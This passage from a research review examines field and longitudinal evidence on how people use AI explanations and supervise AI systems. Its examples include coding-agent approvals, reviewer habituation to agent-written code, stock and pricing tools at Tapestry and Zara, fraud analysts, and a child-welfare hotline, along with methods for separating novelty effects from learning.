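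Default settings can also change the figures. Claude Code originally asked for approval by default, so new users who had not yet explored the settings counted as cautious. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the company made an automated check the default instead of manual approval on most individual and team plans. After that change, users would look trusting if they had never touched the settings.

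The same announcement reports that users approved 97% of requests to take a single step but rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented. Users evidently do not approve everything by reflex. But the gap does not show how carefully they read, because most single steps are probably harmless and a plan contains more to disagree with.

Other evidence suggests that a single measure of supervision can mislead. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 sessions with several coding agents, from developers who had agreed to publish their logs. The developers interrupted the agent in only 4.5% of turns but objected to its work in another 45.7%, for instance by correcting it or reporting a failure. These developers were early adopters working on public projects, and an AI model classified their objections, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere.

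Developers may also review an agent's code more carefully than its actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 users of coding agents. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% said they often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. A command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the finished code, so code review would not reveal the problem. These self-reports do not show whether the habit developed with experience.

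"Experience" also doesn't always mean time spent with the tool. A 2025 study by Sarkar, summarised in RDEL's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?*, found that developers with 6.6 more years of work experience accepted an agent's code at a 6% higher rate. Veteran programmers might accept more code because they give better instructions or judge the result faster, rather than because they have become used to the agent.

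Agents usually display some account of what they are doing, but none of these studies varied these explanations or compared users who saw more of them with users who saw less. The logs therefore show how supervision differs between users, but not whether explanations improve it.

### Following the same reviewers

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who reviewed code changes that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. Reviewers could approve a change, request improvements or just comment. The data covered 11,429 reviews over about seven months of 2025. The study compared each person's earlier reviews with their later ones, which avoided much of the problem of comparing different people.

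| | Earlier reviews | Later reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 30.1% | 36.8% |
| Improvements requested | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Median time from submission to review | 3.9 hours | 13.5 hours |

Of the 400 reviewers, 52% approved a larger share of changes over time, 28% approved a smaller share, and 20% approved the same share. The average number of comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%, from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth.

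Reviewers had not become more lenient towards everybody, since the approval rate for code written by people in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), a follow-up study, describes the change in reviewers' behaviour as small, at a quarter of a standard deviation, and suggests that a change of this size may not show up in overall statistics on the wording of comments. A team leader reading a few reviews each week would probably not notice it.

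Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is habituation, meaning that reviewers check less after many good experiences. They base this partly on the finding that the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also cut their comments most. But better code could produce the same pattern, because a reviewer who finds nothing wrong has less to write. The agents received updates during the study, and the researchers had no measure of the quality of the agents' code. The longer wait before reviews does not show which explanation is right either, because it includes the time a change spent in the queue.

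The researchers also report that approvals rose more with a reviewer's experience than with the date. But each reviewer gained experience as time passed, and half had written 17 reviews or fewer, so it is hard to separate the effect of practice from the effect of better agents.

Approval rates alone cannot answer the question, as a hypothetical example shows. A reviewer checks 100 outputs a month and never rejects a correct one.

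| | Month 1 | Month 6, if the system improves | Month 6, if checking declines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 20 | 12 | 20 |
| Wrong outputs rejected | 15 | 9 | 9 |
| Outputs approved | 85 | 91 | 91 |
| Share of errors caught | 75% | 75% | 45% |
| Errors that get through | 5 | 3 | 11 |

Logged approvals rise from 85 to 91 in both versions of month 6, but the number of errors that get through falls from five to three in one version and rises to eleven in the other.

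*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends several ways to detect such a decline. An organisation can record whether people spend less time on each review while approving as much as before, whether reviews take no longer as the agent's work becomes more complex, and whether people disagree with the agent less often. It can also plant errors and count how many of them reviewers catch. In the example, the reviewer would catch about 15 of 20 planted errors if only the system had improved, and about 9 if checking had declined. Planted errors need safeguards, especially in a hospital, where someone has to remove every one that a clinician misses.

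### Non-use, workarounds and slow drift

Most experiments show participants the explanation, whereas people at work choose whether to open it, which can greatly reduce its practical effect. If an explanation improves accuracy by eight percentage points when people read it, but they read it in only a quarter of cases, the average gain is two points. The Sandia analysts opened explanations for 4 of 17 events, about a quarter. An experiment that showed the chart every time would have estimated its value to people who use it without revealing that few did.

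Observation also reveals workarounds that experiment designers would be unlikely to think of. In the hospital study, one participant made at least one plan a week without RadPlan to stay in practice. Another did a weekly session by hand, which the official records listed as quality assurance for the AI. One group bet a coffee on who could best predict RadPlan's output before running it, much like the prediction tests researchers use to measure mental models. An oncologist treated three instant approvals in a row as a signal to review a case without AI. These habits may affect skill more than the explanations do, and a laboratory task with fixed steps would not allow them.

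Slow drift can be detected only by repeated measurement. The dosimetrist who stopped at one or two plans had made no error that would have prompted an investigation, and the reviewers' approval rate rose by less than seven percentage points between the earlier and later halves of their work. However, repeated measurement cannot show whether the original amount of checking was necessary or whether explanations would have slowed the drift.

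## Randomised and natural experiments inside organisations

The studies of hospital staff who made fewer alternative plans and reviewers who approved more code had no comparison group, so we do not know whether different explanations would have kept these people more careful. A few studies of real work do have one. Some are field experiments, and others are natural experiments, in which an unplanned event, such as a software fault, creates the comparison.

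### Two stock models at a fashion company

At Tapestry, a New York fashion group whose brands included Coach and Kate Spade, employees called allocators decided how many of each product to send to each store. In *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance*, DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues (2022) compared how the allocators used two models that recommended quantities.

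According to Brown, in *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms*, an article from the MIT Sloan School of Management, each model supplied the advice for half of the decisions. The interpretable model was a weighted average of the previous three weeks' sales:

forecast = w₁ × last week's sales + w₂ × sales two weeks ago + w₃ × sales three weeks ago

Suppose the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and a store sold 12, 8 and 4 handbags in those weeks, with the latest week first. The forecast is then 6 + 2.4 + 0.8, or about nine handbags. An allocator can follow every step and see that the latest week accounts for most of the result.

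The other model used machine learning to find patterns in 16 weeks of sales, and it also accounted for promotions and holidays. Allocators could not trace how it produced a number.

When allocators felt very uncertain about demand, they accepted more recommendations from the machine-learning model than from the interpretable one and made better decisions with it, although the two models performed about equally well. The researchers could see what happened in the stores, so they did not have to treat acceptance as success. Brown reports that when allocators overruled the interpretable model, stores ran out of stock more often, sold fewer items and earned less revenue.

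To find out why, DeStefano and colleagues held 31 interviews with 14 employees (ten decision-makers, two managers and two developers). They describe two mechanisms, the first of which is "overconfident troubleshooting". When the simple model recommended something unexpected, allocators looked for the reason, made up a story that connected the sales figures to the recommendation, and overruled the recommendation. In the handbag example, an allocator might decide that last week's 12 sales were a fluke and send only six bags. That may be right, but it requires knowing why the 12 bags sold, and allocators tended to overestimate how well they understood the reasons for sales.

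The researchers call the other mechanism "social proofing". Allocators could not question the machine-learning model in this way, but they knew that respected colleagues had helped develop and test it. When they were unsure, they took this as a reason to accept the model's advice.

A second field experiment also suggests that people read their own beliefs into explanations. *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?* (2022) found that explanations listing the features behind a prediction prompted decision-makers to apply their existing ideas about cause and effect. This led to confirmation bias and affected their confidence in some predictions more than in others.

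### A simple model is not the same as an added explanation

The two models in the Tapestry study differed in more than how easy they were to understand, so the study doesn't show that companies should hide how their models work.

Allocators more often accepted the model that their colleagues had helped to build. DeStefano and colleagues consider this involvement part of the reason for the result, and Brown quotes them as attributing the result to peer involvement combined with a model that allocators could not question. The experiment therefore cannot show what would have happened if the allocators' colleagues had helped to build both models, or neither.

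Allocators may also have thought the simple model was worse. Anyone who knows that it uses only three weeks of sales can see that it cannot anticipate next week's holiday. Two models with the same average accuracy can make different kinds of mistake, and an employee is right to overrule a model whose mistakes are easy to foresee. This probably does not explain the whole result, since overruling the simple model did more harm than good, but allocators could have started with a reasonable doubt and applied it too widely.

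The most important difference for research on explanations is that Tapestry changed the model along with what people could see of it. Most experiments on explanations keep the model the same and give some participants extra information about it. Separating the two would take four versions:

| | Allocators can see how it works | Allocators cannot see how it works |
|---|---|---|
| Three-week average | Tested | Not tested |
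| Machine-learning model | Not tested | Tested |

The experiment compared two diagonally opposite cells. A test of an added explanation would compare the two cells in the bottom row.

The bottom row might well give a different result. The formula for a weighted average describes the model completely, whereas a heatmap or a list of influential features describes only part of a model that remains too complex to follow. The office workers in the study by Tullio and colleagues saw such a list for six weeks and still did not learn how the system combined its signals. Someone who knows so little about a model's structure may find less to dispute, or may imagine a structure and dispute that.

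The way the company divided up the decisions may matter too. If the same allocators used both models, the simple model may have looked crude by comparison. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) models each decision-maker as having a default decision, which they would make without the algorithm, and a degree of responsiveness to its advice, which depends partly on the design of the experiment. An allocator who had seen only the three-week average might have followed it more often.

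The finding is still a useful warning because it comes from employees making real decisions with measurable results. It shows that people can do worse with a model they understand, but not that an explanation of a model they don't understand would have the same effect.

### Showing managers what the system was trying to achieve

Managers at the fashion retailer Zara followed a pricing system more often after the company made one of the system's figures easier to interpret. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023, *Believing in Analytics*) studied seven clearance sales between 2010 and 2013, each lasting around 10 to 12 weeks. Their data cover 374,366 pricing decisions, in 56 countries at the start and 84 at the end.

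At Zara, a manager in each country set the markdowns every week. The company's system forecast demand and recommended the prices that would bring in the most revenue, but managers could override it. In a 2008 pilot in two countries, the system raised clearance revenue by 5.8%. Managers' bonuses depended on revenue, so Zara expected them to follow the recommendations. In the winter sale of 2010, however, managers followed them in only 61% of cases in countries where Zara owned the stores and 46% in franchise countries.

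The managers followed their own rule of cutting the price of anything that would not sell out by the end of the sale, even though keeping the price high and having stock left over is sometimes more profitable. The system recommended a median markdown of zero, while managers chose a median of 20%. For every extra week a product would take to sell out, managers were about one percentage point more likely to depart from the recommended price.

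Zara tried to change this by making two additions to the screen. Before the summer sale of 2011, it added a figure called Y:

Y = revenue from the clearance sale / value of the initial stock at regular prices

Maximising revenue also maximises Y, because the initial stock is fixed. Managers could therefore use Y to see how well they were meeting the system's objective. Before the summer sale of 2012, Zara began also showing managers their own Y for the same products in the same week of the previous year, which let them judge whether a current value of 42, for example, was good.

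The first change had no significant effect. After the second, adherence in franchise countries rose by about 9.5 percentage points relative to countries with Zara's own stores, which closed roughly two thirds of the original gap. Adherence in the two groups was still close a year and a half later, in the winter sale of 2013.

Zara made both changes everywhere at once, so nobody was randomly assigned to see them. The researchers used a difference-in-differences comparison, which subtracts the change in one group from the change in another. If adherence had risen by 12 points in the franchises and by 2 points elsewhere, the estimated effect would be 10 points. This method removes the influence of anything that affected both groups equally, such as a better forecast, but not of anything that affected only the franchises, such as extra training or new managers.

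The comparison group was also unusual because managers of Zara's own stores saw the same new figures and had helped to improve the screen. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *Old Ways of Thinking Cause Managers to Disregard Analytics*, these managers had begun to take Y into account before it appeared on the screen. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca think their estimate may therefore be too low, and describe the results as preliminary.

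They also report that the second change raised adherence most, by 15 points, among the franchise managers who had followed the system least, while adherence fell by 5 points among those who had followed it most. Some of this is probably regression to the mean. A manager whose adherence is unusually low in one sale, partly by chance, tends to be closer to average in the next, even if the screen stays the same. The first change had no effect on average, but adherence fell by 16 points among the managers who had followed the system most, which fits the same pattern.

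Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca doubt that the new display merely reminded managers that the system existed, because the first change would then have worked too. The argument is reasonable, though a second reminder can succeed after the first has failed.

The Zara result does not contradict the Tapestry result, since the two companies made different things easier to understand. Tapestry's allocators could see how the simple model calculated a quantity, which gave them something to dispute. Zara's managers got a clearer view of the system's goal and of their own results, but learned nothing new about how it calculated a price. This is closer to performance feedback than to an explanation, and it addressed the source of disagreement, which was that managers were trying to clear stock while the system was designed to earn revenue.

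### Why adherence is not accuracy

The main result from Zara is about adherence, the share of decisions in which the manager set the recommended price. Like any agreement rate, it includes cases in which the manager would have chosen that price anyway. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca note that they could not observe what a manager had in mind before seeing the recommendation.

Higher adherence does not guarantee better prices either. Similarly, the hypothetical user in the opening section agreed with the system more often by week 8 but made worse decisions.

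*Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity* (2024) expresses the same idea more generally:

result = result if everyone followed the algorithm + gain or loss from people's departures from it

Greater adherence improves results only if the departures it eliminates were harmful. At Zara there is some reason to believe they were, since the pilot had shown that the recommendations worked well and many departures followed the old rule about selling out. Revenue relative to stock was also higher in winter 2013 than in winter 2010, but this is a simple comparison of two sales three years apart, and fashions, customers and the number of countries had changed in the meantime.

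Some managers may also have had information the system lacked, such as the date of a local festival. The data do not show how many useful overrides disappeared along with the harmful ones. This mattered less at Tapestry because the researchers could compare stockouts and sales under the two models.

### Seven versions of a fraud analyst's screen

The fraud experiment by Amarasinghe and colleagues falls between a laboratory study and a field experiment. It used real past transactions with known outcomes, so the researchers could score every decision. Explanations made the analysts slower without improving their decisions.

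The retailer's model gave each transaction a risk score from 0 to 1,000. Software approved everything below 500 and rejected everything above 617, so the analysts saw mainly the cases in between, where the model was least certain. With only three analysts, the researchers could not split them into groups, so they randomly assigned 500 transactions to each of seven versions of the screen. One version showed only the transaction data, and another added the model's score. Three more added the six most influential features, each according to a different explanation method. Of the last two, one listed random features and the other listed plainly irrelevant ones, such as the seconds on the transaction's time stamp.

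To measure the quality of decisions, the researchers calculated how much of the possible revenue the analysts' mistakes would cost the retailer:

share lost = (3 × value of missed fraud + 0.8 × value of blocked legitimate orders) / (4 × value of all legitimate orders)

The weights came from the retailer's data and the analysts' advice. Missing a fraudulent order of $100 counts as a loss of $300, because the retailer loses the goods, pays a surcharge and may attract more fraud. Blocking a legitimate order of $100 counts as a loss of $80, because the customer may pay with another card. A legitimate order counts four times because customers tend to come back.

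This measure can rank decisions differently from accuracy. Because 15% of the transactions were fraudulent, an analyst who approved everything would be right 85% of the time, more often than analysts were with any of the seven screens. But if fraudulent and legitimate orders were equally large, approving everything would cost about 13% of possible revenue, more than analysts lost with any of the screens.

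| What the analysts saw | Revenue lost | Accuracy | Cases referred upwards | Time per case, with penalty | Time per case, without penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction data only | 9.5% | 76.6% | 5.9% | 79 s | 44 s |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 2.2% | 51 s | 38 s |
| Score and TreeSHAP explanation | 9.7% | 81.9% | 3.2% | 67 s | 48 s |
| Score and TreeInterpreter explanation | 10.0% | 80.9% | 2.8% | 66 s | 49 s |
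| Score and LIME explanation | 11.6% | 83.2% | 2.6% | 58 s | 42 s |
| Score and random features | 9.0% | 82.7% | 1.2% | 56 s | 49 s |
| Score and irrelevant features | 9.7% | 81.2% | 1.6% | 62 s | 53 s |

The last column subtracts the ten-minute penalty for each case that an analyst referred to a senior colleague. About 22 of the 28 seconds per case that the score appeared to save came from fewer referrals. The correction also weakens the suggestion that the analysts had learned to ignore explanations by the end, because without the penalty they took about as long with the random features as with TreeSHAP, which they had seen first.

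The earlier experiment with the same analysts found that the score alone made them much less accurate, and that explanations restored most of the lost accuracy. In the new experiment, the score alone improved accuracy, so there was no such loss for explanations to repair. The new cost measure cannot be the only reason for the difference, because explanations did not significantly improve plain accuracy either. The share of fraud is a more likely reason. Half of the cases in the earlier experiment were fraudulent, and analysts who expect mostly legitimate orders may judge badly under those conditions. But the researchers changed several things at once, so they cannot say which one mattered.

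The experiment also does not rule out a moderate effect on catching fraud. Analysts saw only about 75 fraudulent transactions with each version of the screen. They caught 49% with the score alone and 38% with the TreeSHAP explanation, but this 11-point difference has a margin of error of about plus or minus 16 points.

The experiment was also short, and the analysts got no feedback, whereas in their normal work they regularly heard how well they were doing and which cases they had got wrong. In interviews, one analyst described ignoring explanations that made no sense. Another had checked them carefully and expected to speed up if they proved trustworthy. The analysts wanted to see how accurate an explanation had been for earlier transactions and whether it matched their team's past decisions. The clinicians in the study by Ehsan and colleagues had something similar, since they could look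 up how colleagues had handled earlier cases. The fraud analysts might have learned to use explanations over several months with feedback, but nobody has tested this.

### Explaining a disappointing grade

*How Much Information?* (Kizilcec, 2016) tested explanations in an online course by randomly showing students different versions, as websites do with pages in A/B tests. The students had a real interest in the outcome. The study looked at peer assessment, in which students grade each other's work and an algorithm adjusts the marks because some graders are stricter than others.

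Students saw one of three versions. The first gave little information about how the algorithm had arrived at their grade. The second added a paragraph explaining the procedure. The third also showed their peers' original marks and how the algorithm had adjusted each one. Kizilcec then compared students' trust in the grading, taking into account whether they had received the grade they expected.

Students who received a lower grade than they expected trusted the system less, unless they had read the explanatory paragraph. The third version removed this benefit. The Living Library, which summarises research on governance and technology, says that this version completely eroded trust. Among students who received roughly the grade they expected, the amount of information made no difference to trust.

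The third version contained a different kind of information as well as more of it, so the result may not mean that a moderate amount of explanation is best. Suppose that three peers gave a student 70, 80 and 84, and the algorithm turned these into a 72. From the paragraph alone, the student would learn that the system corrects for strict and lenient graders, but with the full figures they would also see that two of the three graders had given a higher mark, which is a specific reason to complain. Tapestry's allocators could similarly dispute individual numbers.

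The Living Library recounts an incident that fits this reading. Professor Clifford Nass raised the marks of students whose teaching assistant graded more strictly than average. When students complained, he emailed the whole class a full explanation of the method, and more complaints followed, some angrier. A single class without a comparison group proves little, but it shows that people can understand a procedure and still object to it.

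Some disappointed students had probably overestimated their work, while others may have been unlucky with their graders. If the paragraph raised trust equally in both groups, it made the second group's trust less well calibrated. The experiment measured what students thought of the system but did not measure reliance, because they had no decision to make with its help. It also measured their reaction to one grade rather than to a series.

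In a commercial A/B test, a company can easily count how many people click on a recommendation with and without an explanation, often among far more users than a researcher could recruit. But a click is a form of agreement, so if an explanation makes a poor recommendation more attractive, the result will look like a success unless the company also records returns, complaints or whether people come back. These tests also need to run long enough to show whether an early effect fades.

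### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes a natural experiment at a hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which reports of possible child abuse or neglect to investigate. A tool showed them a risk score for each report, but for a time, errors in its input data made some of the scores wrong. Deliberately showing staff wrong scores would have been unethical. The researchers later worked out what the correct scores would have been and compared them with the staff's decisions.

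Staff were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. They had changed their decisions after the tool was introduced, so they had not simply ignored it.

The explanation is probably what else the workers knew. They had heard or read the allegations in the report, and they could look up the family's history in the county's records. If two reports had the same high score, correct for one but far too high for the other, a worker who saw only the scores would treat the two families alike. A worker who also knew that the second report described a minor dispute, in a family with no previous contact with the authorities, might decide against an investigation and so avoid the error without noticing that anything was wrong with the tool.

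This is encouraging evidence about case-by-case calibration, from experienced staff making serious decisions. But the researchers did not compare staff who had explanations with staff who did not, so it cannot show what effect the explanations had. It also does not show how trust changes after an error. A failure can reduce people's trust only if they learn of it, and overriding one odd score is different from hearing that the tool has been faulty for months. The single-session experiments on trust repair made failures obvious, so they do not show what happens when errors stay hidden or come to light much later.

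Staff can reject many of a tool's wrong scores and still do no better with it than without it, if they also reject too many correct ones. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity* cites field studies from criminal justice, healthcare and child protection in which people used predictions so imperfectly that their decisions were often no better than unassisted ones.

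### How the field results compare with laboratory expectations

Laboratory studies suggest that explanations raise trust slightly, but the field results vary much more, from lower acceptance of an interpretable model at Tapestry to higher adherence at Zara. Averaging these results would make little sense because the studies involved different information and outcomes. Of the studies above, only the fraud experiment kept the model the same and tested how adding an explanation affected professionals' decisions.

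The child-welfare result looks better than experiments with lay people suggest. In Green and Chen (2019), online participants made predictions with the help of a risk score. They could not judge how accurate the score or their own predictions were, and they did not adjust their reliance to the score's performance. Hotline staff had training and experience, but they also had information that the tool lacked, whereas an online participant who sees only a short case summary has little to check a score against. Laboratory experiments may therefore underestimate how well professionals can catch errors when they have their own sources, but may be accurate for those who work only from the data on the screen.

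A lack of independent information may also explain why explanations helped the fraud analysts so little. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the model picked up the same signals as the analysts, in which case a list of those signals would give them nothing new. *Explainable AI improves task performance* (2024) found that explanations did help factory workers looking for product defects and radiologists looking for signs of disease in chest X-rays. Heatmaps directed them to part of the image, where they could see whether anything was there. Such an explanation is useful because it makes the output quick to check. A fraud analyst who reads that a billing address counted against a transaction still has to find out whether the address is suspicious.

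Uncertainty seems to matter in both settings. In an experiment described in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity*, people made 25 hiring decisions with advice from one of several algorithms. The best results came from an algorithm designed on the assumption that people follow advice only when they are unsure. At Tapestry, the difference between the two models appeared when allocators were very uncertain. An employee who feels sure may not consult the advice, whatever explanation comes with it. A laboratory task that is new to every participant makes nearly everyone unsure, so it may exaggerate how much the form of the advice matters to experienced employees.

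## Separating novelty from learning and lasting effects

Explanations give users of an AI system new information, but they also change what users see, and people often react to a change just because it is a change. A novelty effect is a change in behaviour or ratings that occurs because a feature is new and fades as people get used to it. A new tool can also make people slower or less accurate until they learn to use it. *Novelty and Primacy* (Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues, 2021), which studies product tests at Microsoft, uses "primacy" for engagement that grows as people adopt a feature. Other researchers call the learning period familiarisation.

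A one-session test of explanations can overestimate their lasting benefit because they are new to users, or underestimate it because users are still learning to read them. Suppose heatmaps would improve radiologists' accuracy by five percentage points in the long run. In the first hour, curious radiologists might study every heatmap closely and gain 12 points, or they might spend the hour working out what the colours mean and gain nothing.

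A novelty effect may come from confusion rather than enthusiasm. Microsoft once tested a new button on the msn.com home page that opened a mail app instead of the Outlook website. Clicks on the button rose by 28%, and clicks on the one next to it rose by 27%, but the increase for the mail button shrank quickly from day to day. Sadeghi and colleagues think users were confused and kept clicking in the hope that the button would work as before. A burst of clicks on a new explanation could likewise mean that people can't make sense of it.

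*Facilitating Longitudinal Interaction Studies of AI Systems* (Long, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also identifies placebo effects, in which people rate a tool more highly because they believe in it. Researchers can check for this by giving some participants meaningless explanations, as Amarasinghe and colleagues did when they showed fraud analysts random features. If meaningless explanations improve decisions as much as real ones, the benefit does not come from the information in the explanations.

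### What changes with repeated use

Few studies have measured how the effect of explanations changes over time. Akula and colleagues did, but only in a small test in which people took several sessions to learn to predict a system's behavior. Most of the other evidence comes from AI tools without explanations or from educational software, and applies to explanations only by analogy.

Long, Gero and Chilton (2024), in *Not Just Novelty*, followed 12 computer science researchers for three weeks. In each of ten sessions, participants used a tool built on GPT-4 to write the opening of a Twitter thread about a topic in their field. The tool divided the job into seven steps, such as finding an everyday example, and let users edit the instructions it sent to the model. Eleven of the 12 said they came to understand the tool fully, after 4.27 sessions on average. Ratings of its usefulness averaged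 5.47 out of 7 before that point and 6.32 after. Ratings of the individual steps barely changed, but participants found editing the instructions more useful than before.

The researchers conclude that there was no novelty effect, but their figures don't rule out a short one. Ratings averaged 5.82 in the first session, higher than the average for the whole early phase, so they apparently fell before rising.

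The size of the later rise is also uncertain. The twelfth participant, whose theoretical topics did not suit the tool, never reached full understanding, so all ten of this person's sessions were among the 57 counted as early. If this person's ratings averaged 4 and every session counted equally, the others' early average would be about 5.8, and the improvement would shrink from 0.85 to about 0.5. Nobody in the study wrote without the tool, so some of the improvement may also come from practice at writing.

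A larger controlled experiment suggests that a first session can make a feature look worse than it turns out to be. In *Tailored to you*, 992 people discussed their personal relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. One version adapted its answers to a questionnaire the user had filled in, another to summaries of earlier conversations, and a third did neither. After the first session, people with either personalised version reported being less inclined to follow the chatbot's advice than people with the plain version. This inclination then grew in all three groups, fastest in the questionnaire group. The published estimates imply that the questionnaire group had closed about half of its gap with the plain-version group by the fifth day.

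A one-session study would have found only that personalisation puts people off. However, the evidence that the questionnaire group caught up is weak, with a p-value of 0.046 in one of many exploratory comparisons. The researchers suggest that people dislike a chatbot that seems to know them too soon. This can't explain the initial gap in the group with summaries, because the first session had no earlier conversation to summarise. The researchers note that the different instructions they gave the personalised versions may have caused that gap.

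The difference between two versions can also shrink because people come to like the less popular one more. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had about 2,000 UK adults talk to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. Some versions were warm and tried to build a relationship with the user, while others were cold and formal. People rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale in the first session, but only four points more engaging by the twentieth. Ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points per session and ratings of the cold ones rose by 0.19, so each change accounted for about half of the narrowing.

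The same could happen in a test of explanations. If people without explanations gradually learn to spot the system's errors, the gap between the groups will close even though the people with explanations perform as well as before. Researchers therefore need to look at each group's results as well as the difference between them.

Different measures can also show different trends over time. In the same experiment, ratings of the chatbot's helpfulness remained stable while its appeal declined, and people became sadder about the conversations ending. An explanation may still help users as much as before even if they come to like it less.

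An effect can also shrink and then recover. *Gamification suffers from the novelty effect but benefits from the familiarization effect* (2022) followed 756 university students in Brazil through a 14-week programming course. Some used software with game elements, such as a monster that the class had to defeat together. The effect of these elements on students' activity began to shrink after four weeks and started to recover between the sixth and tenth weeks. An eight-week study might have ended near the low point. But the students without game elements all took the course in 2016, and the others took it in 2017 or 2018, so differences between the years may have influenced this pattern.

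### Comparing new and experienced users on the same day

If the benefit of explanations shrinks over three weeks, the novelty may have worn off, but the cases may also have become harder, or the company may have updated the model. In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) faced this problem when they studied whether people learn to ignore advertisements at Google. Seasonal changes and updates could easily hide the small effects of learning, and the researchers found it practically impossible to correct for these changes statistically.

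One advertising study compared people with long and short exposure on the same day. Some people had seen a changed selection of advertisements for weeks, while others, chosen at random each day, had almost always seen the usual selection. On any given day, both groups saw the changed selection under the same conditions, so any difference in their behaviour had to come from what they had seen before.

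In a hypothetical example, a company uses an AI system to advise staff on insurance claims and randomly divides the staff into three groups. One group never gets explanations, one gets them from day 1, and one gets them from day 20.

| Correct decisions | Day 1 | Day 20 |
|---|---|---|
| No explanations | 70% | 68% |
| Explanations from day 1 | 82% | 71% |
| Explanations from day 20 | 70% | 79% |

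On day 1, explanations raise the share of correct decisions by 12 points. By day 20, the same group is only three points ahead of the group without explanations. But the people who see explanations for the first time on day 20 gain 11 points. The loss of nine points therefore has two parts:

change in the benefit = change in the benefit for first-time users + effect of exposure

−9 = (11 − 12) + (3 − 11) = −1 − 8

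The season, the mix of cases and any model update together account for about one point, while repeated exposure accounts for eight. If the new group had also gained only three points, the drop would have to come from something that made explanations less useful for everybody by day 20, rather than from repeated exposure.

That could include experience with the AI system itself. People in the third group have used the system for 19 days without explanations and may have learned some of its weaknesses. The late starters should therefore be existing users. Newly hired staff would be new to the whole system, so a comparison with them would mix the effects of experience with the explanations and experience with the system.

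Sadeghi and colleagues describe a fuller version, in which further groups start at regular intervals. Researchers can then see when an effect begins to fade and whether it levels off. At Google, people's willingness to click on ads gradually approached a new stable level.

However, every extra group leaves fewer people in each. Detecting the difference between 71% and 79% with the usual 80% chance of success would require about 450 decisions from each group on the day of the comparison. The true number would be higher, because decisions by the same person tend to be alike.

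Sadeghi and colleagues therefore propose a difference-in-differences comparison, like the one at Zara. It needs only two groups and is usually more precise. In the example, accuracy fell by 11 points with explanations and by two points without them, an effect of −9 points. The researcher attributes all nine points to users' experience, unless there is another reason to suspect the season or an update. If an update on day 10 made the system's errors obvious even without an explanation, explanations would become less useful to everyone, and a researcher using the two-group method would mistake this for an effect of exposure.

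The three-group comparison also depends on the researcher assigning people to groups at random, which was not possible in the programming course, and giving the groups equally difficult cases on the day of the comparison.

Another assumption is that the people who drop out of each group are similar. In the insurance example, early starters who find explanations useless might leave during the first 19 days. Those who remain would be the ones who benefit most, while the late starters would still include people who find explanations useless. The benefit would then appear to last longer than it does. Sadeghi and colleagues raise a similar concern about websites, where the users with the most days of exposure are probably the most loyal.

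Equal dropout rates don't prove that the same kinds of people left each group. *Tailored to you* lost about 10% of participants after the first session, with no significant difference between the three versions. The study of programming students excluded those who failed because of poor attendance, who made up 24.2% of the group with game elements and 19.7% of the other group. A company can avoid part of the problem by recording the decisions of all staff in the original groups, including those who have stopped opening explanations.

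Finally, people in one group must not influence those in another. If colleagues discuss the explanations, the late starters will already know something about them by day 20. The company could assign whole offices rather than individuals to each group, but it would then need many offices.

### Whether users have learned or lost interest

Even a perfect comparison of this kind shows only that exposure changed the benefit of explanations, not how it did so. Like the smart home residents in the study by Jakobi and colleagues, people may open explanations less often because they have learned what they can from them or because they have lost interest.

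Click counts cannot distinguish novelty from learning or lasting effects. In *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (2026), people used a tool for judging whether a model treats groups fairly, and how often they clicked on or hovered over explanations did not correlate with how well they understood it. Some participants opened explanations out of curiosity and others out of confusion.

Use can fall as skill grows. Liu, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Artistic Practice Opportunities in CST Evaluations*, gave nine artists a program that gives guidance and feedback on drawings. Over three weeks, the artists used the program less as they moved from trying out its features to choosing those that suited their way of working. The study applies to AI explanations only by analogy, and the artists could also draw in other programs, which may have contributed to the decline.

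A prediction test better distinguishes learning from disengagement if it uses new cases and shows no explanations. Suppose users open explanations for 80% of cases in the first week and 20% in the fourth. If the share of correct predictions rises from 60% to 80% over the same period, they have learned. If it stays at 60%, they have probably disengaged.

People who never had explanations should take the same test, because users can also learn from seeing the system succeed and fail. If their score also rises to 80%, the explanations did not cause the improvement.

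A score may stay flat because the system's errors follow no pattern that a user could learn, or because users have learned that the explanations are not worth reading. The second possibility would fit the Sandia analysts, who rarely opened explanations. Similarly, *Focus on the Long-Term*, the 2015 paper by Hohnhold and colleagues on Google's advertising research, reports that people's willingness to click on advertisements depended on the quality of the ones they had already seen or clicked on. If people ignore explanations because earlier ones were poor, reminding them to look will not help much, and the designer needs to improve the explanations.

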